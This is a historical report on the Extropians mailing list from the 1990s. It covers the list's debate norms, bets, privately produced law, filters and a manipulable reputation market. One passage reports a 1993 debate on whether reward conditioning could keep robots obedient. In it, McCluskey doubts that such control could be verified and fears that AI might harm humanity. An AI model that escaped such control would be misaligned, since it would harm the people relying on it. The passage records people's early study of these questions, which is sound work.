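# Debate norms, moderation and flame wars on the Extropians mailing list

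## What the Extropians list was and what survives of it

The Extropians list was an email discussion forum that began in 1991. Its members expected science and technology to remove most of the limits on human life, including death. They argued about artificial intelligence, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules), cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), digital money and societies without governments. Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all later wrote at length about superintelligent machines, posted there. The members' philosophy and the practical workings of email both affected what happened to warnings about dangerous technology on the list.

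### The owner and the regulars

Perry Metzger, a specialist in computer systems and security, started the list and very soon turned it over to others, Max More recalled in *Re: History/archive of list* (1996). Metzger kept posting very heavily for a while and then "went cold turkey", More wrote in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001). The founding can be dated to within months. In *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996), Hal Finney recalled joining in August 1991 and reckoned that the list must be at or near its fifth birthday.

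Extropy Institute (ExI) came to own the list. Its president was More, an English-born philosopher who had changed his name from Max O'Connor. By April 1993 Harry Shapiro (1993) was signing his messages as "List Administrator of the Extropy Institute Mailing List". Accounts differ on when the Institute began. Natasha Vita-More (2006), its last president, announced its closing in *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*, which gave 1990 as the founding date and named More and Tom Bell as the founders. James Hughes (2002), a critic who wanted a more democratic transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond the human condition), gave 1992 in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. As the Institute's president, Vita-More was better placed to know the date. In either case, More and Bell had been publishing their journal, *Extropy*, since 1988, so the list had a philosophy from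 the start.

Several other people appear repeatedly in this report. Bell, who wrote under the name T.O. Morrow, published an essay in 1991 on privately produced law (PPL), a system in which competing private bodies supply rules and judgments instead of a state. The list later tried this system on itself. Ray Cromwell, a student, wrote the software that ran the list in 1993. Tim May was an early member of the Cypherpunks, a related list about cryptography and privacy, and for a time one of the most active Extropians. Finney, a programmer who helped develop the encryption program PGP, stayed for many years. David McFadzean took over as administrator in 1996. Yudkowsky joined later than most of them and eventually started SL4, a stricter offshoot.

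The Observer (1995), a British Sunday newspaper, described the members as a loose, mostly American group of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. Hughes reports a members' poll from early 2002 in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were male, more than half were under thirty, and 56 per cent chose a libertarian or anarchist label.

### The Extropian principles

More wrote the group's creed, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), and kept revising it. When the list moved to a new server in July 1996, he posted version 2.6 there because he suspected that many newer subscribers had never read the creed. It defines "extropy", the opposite of entropy, as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth", but gives no way to measure it. It also sets out five principles for increasing extropy. Boundless Expansion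 meant seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of political and biological limits. Self-Transformation meant continually improving oneself through reason and experiment. Intelligent Technology meant using science to overcome limits that other people called natural. The other two, Dynamic Optimism and Spontaneous Order, bear most directly on how members argued and governed themselves.

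Dynamic Optimism called for "a rational, action-based optimism, shunning both blind faith and stagnant pessimism". More considered the belief that everything would turn out well by itself a kind of faith, and attacked it because it encourages people to wait. He wrote that problems were "to be acknowledged but not allowed to dominate our thinking", and that the right response to gloom was to find a solution.

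A member with a warning could read this text in two ways. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", which left room for someone who thought a particular machine might kill everyone and wanted to work on preventing it. But he also condemned environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions" and wrote that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us". So a warning with an engineering remedy fit the creed, but a call to stop development looked a lot like the defeatism that members were supposed to dismiss, and a reader could make that judgment before considering the argument.

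Spontaneous order is order that arises from many people's free choices without anyone directing it. The standard example, which More also used, is a market, where prices carry more information than any committee could collect, so nobody needs to be in charge. More allowed that planned orders "have their place", but he wrote that central command constrains exploration and dissent, and he rejected control by "self-proclaimed experts". He added that a self-ordering society needs tolerance and self-restraint, and he wanted its members to hold themselves to demanding standards of rational behaviour.

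The principle that order grows out of free choices put the Institute in an awkward position as the owner of a forum. It implied that the natural way to fix a bad discussion was to give readers better tools or let them make contracts with each other, and that an owner who silenced people had to justify it. The same principle gave members an objection to any plan to put a dangerous technology under a central authority, whatever the danger was.

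Both the list of principles and their wording changed over time. Finney, rereading old messages in 1996, noticed that the 1991 version had no Spontaneous Order or Intelligent Technology. It had "Cooperative Diversity" instead, which he thought might be a better term than Spontaneous Order, since in some sense everything that happens is spontaneous, including governments. In October 1998, *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) replaced Spontaneous Order with Open Society. Hughes read the new text as a more moderate libertarianism, but found that most people on the list remained staunch libertarians. Subscribers did not have to agree to the principles. More presented them as attitudes that Extropians shared "to various degrees", and many people on the list disagreed with some of them.

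### How an email list works

On a mailing list, a subscriber sends a message to the list's address, and a program sends a copy to every other subscriber. Replies under the same subject line form a thread. On the Extropians list, the program also rewrote each message's header so that pressing "reply" addressed the whole list. McFadzean (1996), in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, explained to subscribers that anyone who wanted to answer a single person had to type that person's address. This detail mattered because it made a private quarrel take more effort than a public one.

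List members constantly complained about the volume of mail. In January 1994, *mailing list software* (Cromwell 1994) put the average at 50 messages a day. At a minute each, reading them all would take fifty minutes a day. A careless message takes a few minutes to write, but several hundred people may each spend a minute finding out that it was not worth reading. The list also cost the Institute money, because it rented space on a commercial machine. *Re: META: Re: a horrible conspiracy revealed!* (Cromwell 1993) listed charges for processor time, disk space and mail bandwidth.

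Members called the share of messages worth reading the signal-to-noise ratio, a term borrowed from engineering. What counts as noise depends on the reader. The noise that bothered people most was the flame, an insulting message, and a long public exchange of flames was a flame war. Flame wars often centered on the ad hominem, which on this list meant any attack on a person in place of an answer to the argument.

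Filtering and moderation are the two remedies for unwanted messages. A filter, or killfile, stops one reader from receiving messages from a given person or thread. Cromwell's program filtered at the source, so a subscriber who typed an "exclude" command never received the unwanted mail. Everyone else still did, and the subscriber could still see the excluded person's words quoted in other people's replies. Moderation is any action by a forum's owners to limit who may post or what they may post about, and it changes the forum for everybody. Filters suit believers in spontaneous order very well. They save readers time, but they don't stop a newcomer from seeing a flame war and leaving.

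May thought people worried about noise too much. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996), he compared a good list to a crowded, loud and contentious bar, and a polite list to an empty bar with a few drunks staring into their beers. He argued that readers can always filter a busy list, but that it is hard to bring a dead one back above what he called critical mass. His example was the Extropians list. He and Metzger had both left by early 1994, and he had since heard that traffic was below one message a day.

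That figure was hearsay from a man who had left the list, but the direction was right. In June 1994, James Wilson forwarded the list's own weekly count to the Cypherpunks (*Extropians List Statistics*, 1994). The count was 24 messages from 21 people, or about three a day, down from 50 a day in January. We can't tell the cause from the count, because the departure of two very heavy posters, the rules that annoyed them and exhaustion after a noisy year would all have lowered it.

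### From a private list to a public archive

In November 1992 the list ran from an address at MIT. During 1993 it moved to a program that Cromwell and Shapiro had developed, which Cromwell had written under contract and the Institute owned. Some members later remembered the list as paid. Harvey Newstrom, whom Yudkowsky quoted in *Re: Nextropians* (1999), wrote that it "used to be a paid-members-only list". But in September 1993 Cromwell described a subscription of about $5 to $10 a year as only a proposal, so any paid period probably began later, and its length is uncertain.

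The list opened to the public in the mid-1990s. In August 1996 More wrote that it "has always been private, but now it's not". By then it had a new server and a web archive, which More said in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (1996) had started a couple of weeks earlier. A successor list, extropy-chat, later took over on a new platform and outlived the Institute, which closed in 2006.

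Under the list's privacy policy, a subscriber needed the author's permission to forward a message to anyone outside, according to Tim Freeman (1996) in *History/archive of list*. An early member recalled in *Re: PR disasters* (2000) that subscribers also agreed not to store other people's messages without their consent. By this account, the policy was meant to encourage candour, because people would censor themselves if they expected their words to cause them trouble later. Max More confirmed that one concern was posts getting back to an employer. He rejected Freeman's guess that the policy began after somebody tried to sell the archives, and denied that there was any secret about it.

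Freeman concluded that whatever was valuable on the old list was "essentially lost". Three years later, Yudkowsky heard the same thing and compared it, in capital letters, to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999), in his own *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, saying that he had practically all of it and believed at least two other people did too. Finney had also mentioned having archives. The early messages therefore probably survived in a few private collections, at least into the late 1990s. They have no public archive, and in a 2006 remark reprinted by CryptoCoinsNews (2014), Finney blamed a policy of "quasi-secrecy" for the loss of much of that discussion.

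Most of the evidence for the years before 1996 comes from what Extropians posted at the time to the Cypherpunks list, whose archive is public, and from what they remembered afterwards. The posts are better evidence, but they mainly cover what interested Cypherpunks readers. Filtering software and digital money are therefore well documented, but there is little record of what Extropians were writing to each other about AI in 1992.

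Members remembered the early list differently. The member writing in 2000 called the early days "heady and exciting", and Finney ranked the lost discussions among the most engaging that he and others had known. Bell, writing as Morrow (1999) in *Re: Nextropians: Where R They Now?*, instead recalled "a bad infection of argumentative and poorly-informed subscribers" and at least one expulsion, after which the person expelled apparently came back under false names. As a founder of the Institute, he had some reason to defend the 1999 list against comparisons with the earlier one, but May's posts from the time support him. In November 1992, May (1992), in *Cypherpunks List (fwd)*, still described the Extropians as relatively free from flames and personal attacks. Eleven months later, May (1993), in *Options for Speech on Cypherpunks*, looked back on a year of too many messages and, at times, too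 much rancor.

The surviving record is much larger from July 1996 onward. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post by the maker of a searchable copy, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. That is more than forty a day, so traffic had recovered from the slump of 1994. Including extropy-chat brings the count to 256,000. A veteran of both lists commented under the post that there is a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives, after technical trouble on the old platform. Members knew their posts would go into a public archive, because McFadzean's welcome message warned every new subscriber. If the early members were right about candour, some doubts about the shared philosophy may have stayed in private mail.

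## Arguing by email: quoted replies, challenges and bets

People on the Extropians list usually argued through point-by-point replies, quoting a message in pieces and answering each piece beneath it. A typical email program copied the original message into the reply and put a mark such as ">" before every line. The writer then split up the copy and typed answers in the gaps. Most of the early arguments are lost, but a few digests (bundles of messages sent as one email) survive from the summer of 1993, in copies delivered to Max More. They contain the original exchanges, so readers don't have to rely on later recollections of those disputes.

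### How a dispute ran

In July 1993 the roboticist Hans Moravec sent the list a book chapter, "The Age of Robots", in which machines take over nearly all human work. The *Extropians Digest* (1993) of 26 July contains several replies. Paul Cisek picked out a passage describing chaotic systems such as the weather as unpredictable but highly controllable, and asked how that was possible. Moravec answered within three hours that a chaotic system is predictable over very short times, so a controller can keep nudging it back on course, as a cyclist does.

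Robin Hanson responded to the whole chapter, quoting nine passages and writing a sentence or two under each. Moravec expected that the working day would have to shrink to almost nothing to keep everyone usefully employed. Hanson replied that people could be useful all day, and that the question was whether they would rather not work. Moravec expected superintelligent foresight to settle most conflicts peacefully, and Hanson asked whether stupidity really caused wars. He then combined longer extracts into what he took to be the core of the chapter, a peaceful socialist Earth beside a ruthless scramble in space. He asked why people wouldn't enforce limits in the rest of the solar system if they had the power to enforce them on Earth, and why such limits would survive on Earth if competition would doom them in space.

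Thirteen minutes later Hanson posted a separate message about when rich people choose to work, with a small algebraic model. The next evening a reader who signed as Jay Prime Positive quoted a few lines of the model. He objected that it compared hours with something apparently measured in units of satisfaction, and asked what it would mean to add the two. In a day and a half, a conversation about automation had led to separate arguments about weather control, the economics of leisure and the units of a variable.

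Email arguments split easily in this way. A message with nine objections can get nine answers, and the next person can break up each of those, so the dispute grows with every round unless people drop points. Members often gave the split-off discussions new subject lines. One from that week reads "Homosexual tendencies (was: future problems)", and the digest of 1 August lists a thread on cryonics organisations that began as a discussion of who was signed up for cryonics.

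An important point could end up under a heading that had little to do with it. In the digest of 27 July, under "Wage Competition", Peter McCluskey joined an argument about controlling robots that was already several replies deep. Moravec had proposed a built-in conditioning system to reward a robot for doing what its builders wanted. Someone posting as "fnerd" had suggested that the simplest version was a button the owner controlled, and objected that if the robot had most of the intelligence, the owner would become a small part of the combined system. Moravec had replied that he meant a program inside the robot that would make it feel good whenever it judged that its owner was happy.

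McCluskey answered that this depended on how people first built a mind as capable as a human one. If they designed it piece by piece, as classical AI researchers hoped to, control was not hard to imagine. He thought two other routes were more promising. One was uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, and uploaded people would clearly refuse to be slaves. The other was to grow intelligence in artificial neural networks, using a fair amount of simulated evolution. Such a system would become intelligent through rewards for independent thought, which would be hard to combine with rewards for servility, and he could not think how anyone would verify that the conditioning worked as intended. On the discussion's original question about big upcoming problems, he said his greatest worry was that AI would harm the human race, out of hostility or "merely the indifference we show to ants",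 before he and his friends could upload.

The quoted replies helped McCluskey because each objection had led to a more exact account of where the robot's rewards would come from, and he could respond to that account. But the warning came in the last paragraph of a message in a thread about wages. Anyone who skipped that thread missed it, and the list was about to adopt software that let subscribers exclude whole threads.

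### Replies to everyone

By the summer of 1993, the list software sent replies to the whole list by default, as the headers of the digests show. When the Cypherpunks considered borrowing the software that year, Ray Cromwell listed among its advantages that even the old version would add a header line that did this to their mail. Two people arguing over the units of a variable were therefore still writing to everyone, unless one of them moved the exchange to private email.

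In rules posted in *Meta*, Mike C. (1997), who was handling formal complaints for the list, wrote that if a message had no signature line, a member might have to open it in a text editor just to find the sender's address.

The same rules discouraged "over-quoting" because of the volume of traffic. "Just a couple of lines" was usually enough to remind people who hadn't been paying attention. Members could still reply point by point. The rule may even have strengthened the bad habit of quoting a claim without the argument for it, since a couple of lines seldom have room for both. Not everyone complied. In June 2000 Carl Bonzer, in *Re: Delaney vs. Lorrey* (2000), reproduced an opponent's message, with Bonzer's own earlier message inside it, and added a few short paragraphs.

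### What the form rewarded, and what it cost

The participants mostly argued this way without discussing its benefits, so the benefits given here are inferred from their messages. Readers can see the exact words being disputed, which makes it harder to answer something the other person never wrote without being noticed. They can also catch small errors, such as Hanson's mistake with units, and examine each step of a sweeping argument separately.

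A September 1996 thread on runaway machine intelligence, the idea that an AI able to improve itself would improve faster and faster, is an example. An opponent told Hanson that such feedback loops were unprecedented, so looking for comparisons was useless. In *Re: Darwinian Extropy* (1996), Hanson quoted this and gave a precedent: research feeds back into education, and humanity gets better at learning as it learns more, but without exploding. The opponent also argued that human intelligence ranges from "moron to Einstein", so a world in which everyone was Einstein's equal must surely be different. Hanson agreed, but this didn't weaken his case, because the dispute was about speed. In another message, he responded to the claim that a superintelligence could understand and reprogram itself. He asked why it would understand itself any better than people understand themselves, and why understanding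 would lead to much improvement. Replying this way separated the premises, so even readers whom Hanson didn't convince knew which ones needed defending. Because each point gets its own reply, the format is less suited to judging whether several partial answers add up.

Participants complained of losing the main point. In the digest of 27 July 1993, Stanton McCandlish defended the view that surroundings matter more than genes in sexual orientation. He had to explain to Perry Metzger that "beg to differ" referred to one sentence of Metzger's and not to the next. Richard Kennaway, who numbered his answers, quoted McCandlish's remark that he could not help suspecting peer pressure, and replied that anyone who really meant that had "a very limited mind". McCandlish wrote back that Kennaway had missed his point. He admitted that the example was incomplete but hardly thought this invalidated the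 larger idea.

The same digest shows how much stamina mattered. It holds fourteen items, including a duplicate and an automatic report, all from about four hours of one night, and McCandlish wrote six of them. Cromwell later said that the list had at one time averaged 150 to 300 messages a day, most of them from a handful of people. Some members probably won arguments by continuing to reply after others had stopped. A member who had time to answer only two of nine objections could easily seem to have conceded the other seven, since readers could not tell from his silence whether he had been refuted or had gone to bed.

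### Challenges to bet

Quoting helped least when two people flatly contradicted each other. Each would assert a statistic without a reference, and the thread would go on as "is so" and "is not". The list's remedy was to challenge the other person to bet. Cromwell explained to the Cypherpunks in May 1994 that with money at stake, somebody would finally look for the citation.

Tim May had left the Extropians that January, after nineteen months. In *Extropians Justice* (1994) he quoted Cromwell's explanation piece by piece and replied to each part. Most of his message concerned the list's private legal code, but he also disliked the bets. He wrote that a challenge typically led to new charges and clarifications, then to a boring public debate about the terms, the standard of judgment and who would hold the money. He could recall one fairly good case, involving Hanson, in which the loser admitted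 losing and "may have even paid up". Every other challenge he saw had drifted, made bystanders choose sides, and fizzled out. He advised ignoring bogus claims.

Cromwell's reply, *Re: Extropian Justice* (1994), also quoted May's message in pieces. It cut off the passage on bets mid-sentence, at the words "some bet", just before Hanson's name. It therefore left out the one success May remembered, although this was the best evidence for Cromwell's side, as well as May's account of how the other challenges had fizzled.

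Below the trimmed quotation, Cromwell agreed that betting had worked better in theory than in practice, but he defended it as a way to stop endless contradiction. He said Metzger would often end a standoff by offering to bet a huge sum that he was right. This often quieted the other person, though the question might stay open because nobody took the bet. The exchange showed that May judged bets by whether they settled anything, while Cromwell was content if they produced some quiet.

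Cromwell also mentioned an alternative, Derek Zahn's "accountability society", which had one positive result and almost none of the flaming that bets caused. He did not explain how it worked or what the result was.

Neither man asked why someone might not reply to one of Metzger's offers. The other person might have doubted his own facts, but he might also have been short of money or unwilling to spend a month negotiating over a judge. Few people can afford to accept an offer large enough to end an argument, so a rich or reckless member can silence others with one whether or not he is right.

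### The quantum computer bet

One failed bet is recorded in some detail, though only from one side. James Donald, who posted to both the Extropians and Cypherpunks lists, described it to the Cypherpunks in *Factoring with a quantum computer (Citation)* (1994). He had claimed on the Extropians list, without giving a source, that quantum computers could solve in polynomial time some problems that ordinary computers could not. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual test of whether a method stays practical on large problems. By Donald's account, Michael Price called him an idiot and a crackpot and offered to bet £5,000 (about $7,500 at the time).

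Donald accepted. He wanted someone who had published on quantum computing in a refereed journal to judge the bet and hold the stakes. Price reluctantly agreed to a qualified judge but insisted that the money go to people whose business Donald distrusted. Donald tried to shame him into putting up the money elsewhere. Donald wrote that his insults got him expelled for flaming Price and defaming the board of the Extropy Institute. May quotes Cromwell as saying instead that Donald was removed only because he had forged a message to look as if it came from Metzger. May recalled declining to judge an "unresolvable" bet about quantum computers, possibly this one.

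Even informed people found the question hard. On 9 May 1994, Hal Finney replied to a Cypherpunks message that quoted the abstract of a Cornell University talk claiming that quantum computers could factor numbers in polynomial time. Finney wrote that he would be surprised if they could. As he understood it, such a machine could calculate n times faster but would have only one chance in n of delivering the answer. *Algorithms for Quantum Computation* (Shor, 1994) showed that quantum computers can factor in polynomial time, while every known method for ordinary computers takes longer. This settled the theoretical question without anyone having to agree on who held the money. If Donald reported the quarrel fairly, the man who had offered £5,000 was wrong, which counts against the idea that a big stake signals good evidence.

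Two years later, when a member of the Cypherpunks list wished for more wagers there as a cure for flame wars, Donald (1996) replied in *Re: 5th protect password?* that betting had been "totally unsuccessful" on the Extropians list. He said that with money at stake, people stopped trading careless insults and instead manoeuvred to get a corrupt judge, intimidate the other side, or hide the fact that they were backing out. He thought a $100 bet would work, but that people would be tempted to raise the stake and win by bluffing, and he expected much worse results at $500. Donald had a grievance, but May, who had no money in any of these bets, described the same quarrels over terms and judges. The bluffs he described also look a lot like the huge offers that Cromwell remembered as helpful. May (1997) came to a similar verdict on the list's private courts and its market in members' reputations,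 recalling in *Experiments on Mailing Lists* that debate about how to design them had taken up much of the list's traffic.

### Wording the claim

Members kept challenging each other after the list opened to the public. Hanson had meanwhile proposed a market version, Idea Futures, in which people trade coupons that pay out if a stated claim comes true, and the price shows how likely the traders think it is. Traders don't have to find an opponent with enough money, but they still need a claim that a judge can decide. In March 1998 Finney wanted to register a claim about quantum computers and suggested factoring a 50-bit number as the test. John Clark objected that factoring was among the hardest things to ask of such a machine and that, as Finney had pointed out, somebody could cheat with an ordinary computer because the number was so small. The exchange survives in *Re: Reasonable Quantum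 Computer Target?* (1998). Arguing about terms was useful here because nobody had yet staked money or pride, and both men were trying to find a test that worked.

Challenges made in anger went worse. In June 2000, after Michael Lorrey had called another member an idiot, Bonzer proposed a $1,000 bet that the man would outscore Lorrey on an IQ test. Lorrey had just said that he would put money down "right now". He asked which test, then decided that the matter wasn't worth $1,000 and that psychologists were of doubtful sanity. Bonzer called him a coward and said he had won a six-pack of beer in a side bet that Lorrey would back out. The following year, Harvey Newstrom offered to bet up to a million dollars against a prediction that the United States would have a robot president. In *Re: Extropian principles* (2001), J. R. Molloy said that presidents all looked rather robotic and asked how anyone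 would prove that one was or was not a robot.

Some of the same people were still betting years later on the forum LessWrong, whose *bets registry* lists the wagers. Hanson has a $3,000 bet there, tied to a stock index, on whether the first machine minds to dominate computing will be copies of human brains or programs written from scratch. Nobody could collect on a correct prediction of human extinction, so Yudkowsky's opponent, who posted as "Unknown", paid him $10 in advance in 2008. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to making it friendly and the world does not end.

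## Private law, filters and a reputation market, 1992–1995

The Extropians tried to control quarrels on their list with the kind of institutions they hoped would replace governments. Tom Bell had argued in his 1991 essay that competing private bodies could supply law. David Friedman, an economist who had defended the same idea for years, posted on the list. By the summer of 1993, members could bring charges over insults and trade shares in each other's reputations, and software for blocking each other's mail was almost ready.

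### How private law should work

Under privately produced law, people buy protection from an agency much as they buy insurance. When customers of two agencies quarrel, the agencies settle the dispute under rules they have negotiated. In the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August 1993, Friedman explained why this should produce good rules. If changing a rule would benefit the two agencies' customers overall, the agencies will want to agree on the change, with a side payment if one agency's customers lose by it. The law tends to become efficient without a legislature because the agencies produce it for sale.

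Friedman's message was about copyright, which he thought was an exception. The agencies make their contracts in pairs, so they ignore the effects on everyone else. Suppose a writer and a reader consider agreeing that the reader must pay to copy the writer's work. They bear the whole cost of negotiating and enforcing the agreement, but most of the benefit from the writer's slightly higher output goes to people who have signed nothing. If n people have not agreed to respect the writer's rights, Friedman reckoned that the pair would count only 1/(1 + n) of the benefit. They will sign only if that share exceeds their costs, so a rule can be worth having for everybody and still not be worth adopting for any two people. He concluded that a society with private law and no state would probably have no copyright, even if copyright was desirable. He considered this a flaw in the system, but not a fatal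 one.

Robin Hanson questioned in the *Extropians Digest* of 9 August whether pairs of people gained by giving up copyright. If they did, he argued, they should already be contracting out of it, and publishers should be trying to sell each reader the right to copy all their future books. He suspected that the argument's mistake concerned the price a seller could charge other customers, but said he was only an amateur in economics.

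Friedman's exception also fits a mailing list. When one member insults another, everyone else receives the insult and all the replies. If the two members' agencies agree on a rule against insults, most of the benefit goes to the other readers. On a list of several hundred people, by Friedman's formula, the two parties would take into account less than one per cent of that benefit. Private contracts might therefore settle an injury between two members, but they would do little about noise, which members complained about most.

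Private law could also be oppressive. *Re: Lorrey's Dreaded Psychoses* (1997) gave the example of a religious majority that chose a law that made it a crime not to pray. In theory, unbelievers might be able to buy different rules, but the price could be prohibitive. The message added that the list had still discussed private law favourably.

### Charges, warnings and suspensions

Ray Cromwell described the legal code to the Cypherpunks in 1994, in a message that Tim May quoted in *Extropians Justice*. The code was meant to keep down flames when the list carried 150 to 300 messages a day. It prohibited verbal assaults in heated debates. A member who felt insulted could "press charges", and if there was evidence, the accused usually got a warning. After three warnings, a member lost the right to post for 24 to 72 hours, so that everyone could cool down.

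The penalty was short but well suited to people who won arguments by outlasting their opponents. At the volume Cromwell gave, a member suspended for three days would be unable to answer 450 to 900 messages. The code did not restrict what members argued about, so they could defend any opinion as long as they did it civilly.

Members were supposed to complain to their own protection bodies, which would negotiate with each other. But Harry Shapiro, the list's administrator, signed an administrative notice in *Extropians Digest V93 #0394* (17 July 1993) directing members to send formal complaints to the same address as administrative requests.

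Shapiro also decided what was on topic. That week he had declared a moratorium on a debate about whether rituals could improve people's mental abilities. Mark McFadden acknowledged that he and the others had been asked to shelve the subject, then wrote several more paragraphs about it, including a joke about the burns a control group would suffer in a fire-walking experiment. Dave Krieger said he had replied before seeing the announcement and had not meant to undermine Shapiro's authority. But he thought the list had to define clearly which part of the subject was relevant, or it would shut off discussion of techniques that really helped people. Although the list was supposed to be testing private law, this was ordinary moderation, and neither man suggested that Shapiro needed their agency's consent.

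### Who could start a protection body

May recalled in 1997 that anyone could form a protection body, so he created one with himself as the only member. The list's rules did not prevent this, and he became his own justice system, "not bound by any other systems". He considered settling disputes privately the most absurd of the experiments, because nobody had much incentive to judge rationally.

Harvey Newstrom had the opposite experience. In *Re: Improving the list* (1999), he recalled announcing, as the first paid member of the list, that he was forming his own PPL. Nobody knew who he was or what he believed in, and ExI would not set one up for him. He remembered being "quite a jerk about it" and insisting that ExI either approve his PPL or stop sending welcome messages saying that anyone could form one at any time. He finally admitted that he didn't want a PPL and had only been making a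 point. Most of the others didn't want to run one either, but they were sure they didn't want to be under anyone else's. ExI settled the matter by declaring itself the "default" PPL for everyone and ruling that nobody could form another without its approval.

A few days later, a subscriber called KPJ quoted a fuller account by Newstrom in *Re: META: Improving the list* (1999). According to Newstrom, a trusted friend of ExI declared himself the first PPL and received full approval. When unknown newcomers tried to do the same, ExI refused. They asked why, and what the procedure was, but ExI didn't have one yet. When it tried to write one, it became clear that members could govern themselves only with ExI's permission. Newstrom thought this was a perfectly reasonable demand for a list owner to make, but that it ruined the experiment.

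These two memories are compatible. Newstrom doesn't name the trusted friend, but he remembered only one other PPL, and May was one of the most active members, so the friend could have been May. ExI may also have become stricter with time. The subscription fee was still a proposal in September 1993, so the first paid member probably made his request after that, when ExI was preparing to charge or had already begun.

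A larger problem was that a protection agency on the list had nothing to withhold. In Friedman's theory, agencies bargain because each can make trouble for the other's customers. ExI ran the server that delivered everybody's mail, so only ExI could enforce a sentence on someone who refused to accept it. May's one-man agency could ignore every other agency, but it could not have protected him from Shapiro. KPJ suggested dividing the list into smaller lists, each with its own PPL, and keeping the ExI list as a hub where they could work out their differences. That would have given each agency its own forum to exclude people from, though KPJ recognised that ExI might not want to lose that much control.

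According to Newstrom, members who wanted to see a real experiment lost interest, and the rest just wanted a discussion list. He thought everyone eventually agreed that ExI should run the list as it saw fit and that anyone who wanted self-rule could start another one. KPJ replied that unanimous consent is easy to get after removing the opposition.

Some members had disputed ExI's ownership of the list. May told the Cypherpunks about this in *Re: Cyberspace, Crypto Anarchy, and Pushing Limits* (1994), replying to Hal Finney, who had asked whether a list belongs to the people who run it or to the contributors who give it its value. May thought the Cypherpunks list belonged in some sense to the group, since it would survive if its manager left or the owner of its machine took the machine away. But he had no patience with Extropians who claimed that taking part gave them "squatters rights" to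 a say in running their list.

### Filters and quotas

Filters needed no judge and no agreement between members. Subscribers could block a person or thread with the "::exclude" command, or choose to receive only messages on certain topics or from certain people. May remembered that they could also request a single message from someone they had filtered, which was useful when others were all replying to it.

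Shapiro planned to start moving subscribers to the new software on 9 August 1993, in batches of 30 or 40 a day, according to a message in the *Extropians Digest* of 26 July. On the afternoon before the move, Dean Tribble tried to get rid of a thread about physics, but his message, which read only "exclude thread::", went to the whole list as part of that thread.

Cromwell hoped that this software would eventually replace the courts. In his reply to May, he wrote that he and Shapiro were going beyond PPLs to create programs for "personal justice", in which readers would protect themselves with filters and records of reputation. He appealed to spontaneous order and to the economist Ronald Coase's theorem that people who can bargain easily will trade their way to an efficient result whoever holds the rights at the start. He also had a practical reason, since without filters on the Cypherpunks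 list he had to deal every day with the flood of messages that one notorious poster generated. He thought deleting troublemakers was a good short-term solution on a list with such simple software. He expected the noise to become a "tsunami" when the general public got email accounts.

Stanton McCandlish wanted to divide the list instead. On 31 July 1993 he announced that he had to leave for a while because the list was taking up too much of his time and disk space. For about the fifth time, he proposed one list for serious Extropian subjects, with a strictly enforced rule about staying on topic, and another for chatter and flame wars. He wrote that finding anything useful on the existing list was like looking for a physics book in a huge bin of romance novels and comics, and admitted that he had contributed to the traffic. A filter could have removed the people and threads he disliked, but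 only after he had identified each one. On later forums, some people argued against relying on killfiles at all.

The administrators also tried quotas on how many messages a person could post. A quota addresses the problem Cromwell described, since a handful of people were writing most of the mail, but it restricts careful replies as much as insults. May wrote in 1996 that the quotas, and systems for rating posters and their posts, were well-intentioned failures and "cures that were worse than the problem". He said people kept looking for weaknesses in the experiments and inventing workarounds, so the number of off-topic posts increased. He didn't say how many messages the quota allowed or how long it lasted.

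### A market in reputations

In 1993, members began trading shares in each other's reputations on the Hawthorne Exchange, or HEx. Brian Holt Hawthorne, who signed as "Rowan", ran it by email. Besides members, it listed organisations such as the cryonics company Alcor and subjects such as AI, God and PPL. People paid in an invented currency called the thorne. The name probably came from Hawthorne's surname, though May later thought it came from a programmer called Thorne.

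Every night the exchange mailed out a table of prices. It calculated the market value of each reputation by multiplying the last trading price by the number of shares outstanding. As of 26 July 1993, the last share in May (symbol TCMAY) had sold for 2 thornes, so the 6,000 shares outstanding were valued at 12,000 thornes. The whole market was valued at about 419,000 thornes, three quarters of it in shares of the exchange itself. Nobody had yet bought any of the 10,000 shares in PPL. By the next night's report, 400 were outstanding, worth 40 thornes altogether.

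These totals were mostly fictional, because people controlled the supply of their own shares. Perry Metzger had a million shares in himself, of which 66 were outstanding at 25 thornes each. In July, Nick Szabo, who later became well known for his work on digital money, complained that several reputations were selling for over a thousand times what they were worth. He wrote that prices showed skill at price-fixing and had practically nothing to do with reputation. Metzger replied that he had not fixed his own price. He blamed the lack of a real two-way market, because most shares belonged to the people they represented and much of the time nobody was really bidding for them or offering them.

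Heath Goebel and his brother openly pushed up their own prices to demonstrate the problem. Goebel believed members would have ignored a mere complaint, since their unofficial motto was that talk is cheap. Hawthorne said he had drafted new rules before the brothers started, but agreed that they had provided a good example of what the rules were for. Metzger then offered about 300,000 of his shares to other members to comply. Craig Presson wanted fewer regulations and worried that the list would "evolve our own SEC", the agency that regulates American stock markets.

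May took advantage of the same weakness. He used his starting thornes to buy shares in himself, which drove up their price. Then he paid $15 in real money for the thornes of a member who wasn't interested in playing, and used them to buy many more shares. According to Moneyness' *The bootstrapping of Thorne, Magic Money, and Cyberbucks* (2017), a blog history of early digital currencies, a dollar was worth between 100 and 1,000 thornes, so $15 would have bought between 1,500 and 15,000.

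May didn't date his purchase, but the price table for 9 August 1993 shows 4,000 TCMAY shares outstanding and a last sale at 0.75 thornes, for a total value of 3,000 thornes. At that price, even 1,500 thornes would have bought half of the shares. Buying just one could have changed his apparent reputation, because the exchange valued every share at the price of the latest trade. A single sale at 2 thornes would have raised the listed total from 3,000 to 8,000. When he left the list in January 1994, he had the largest portfolio on the exchange, which he thought showed how little such a market had to do with reality.

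Prices could also change sharply without any sign of a plot. Shares in Finney fell from 10 thornes to 0.75 between 26 July and 9 August, while the number outstanding stayed the same. Members' opinion of him is unlikely to have fallen that much in two weeks.

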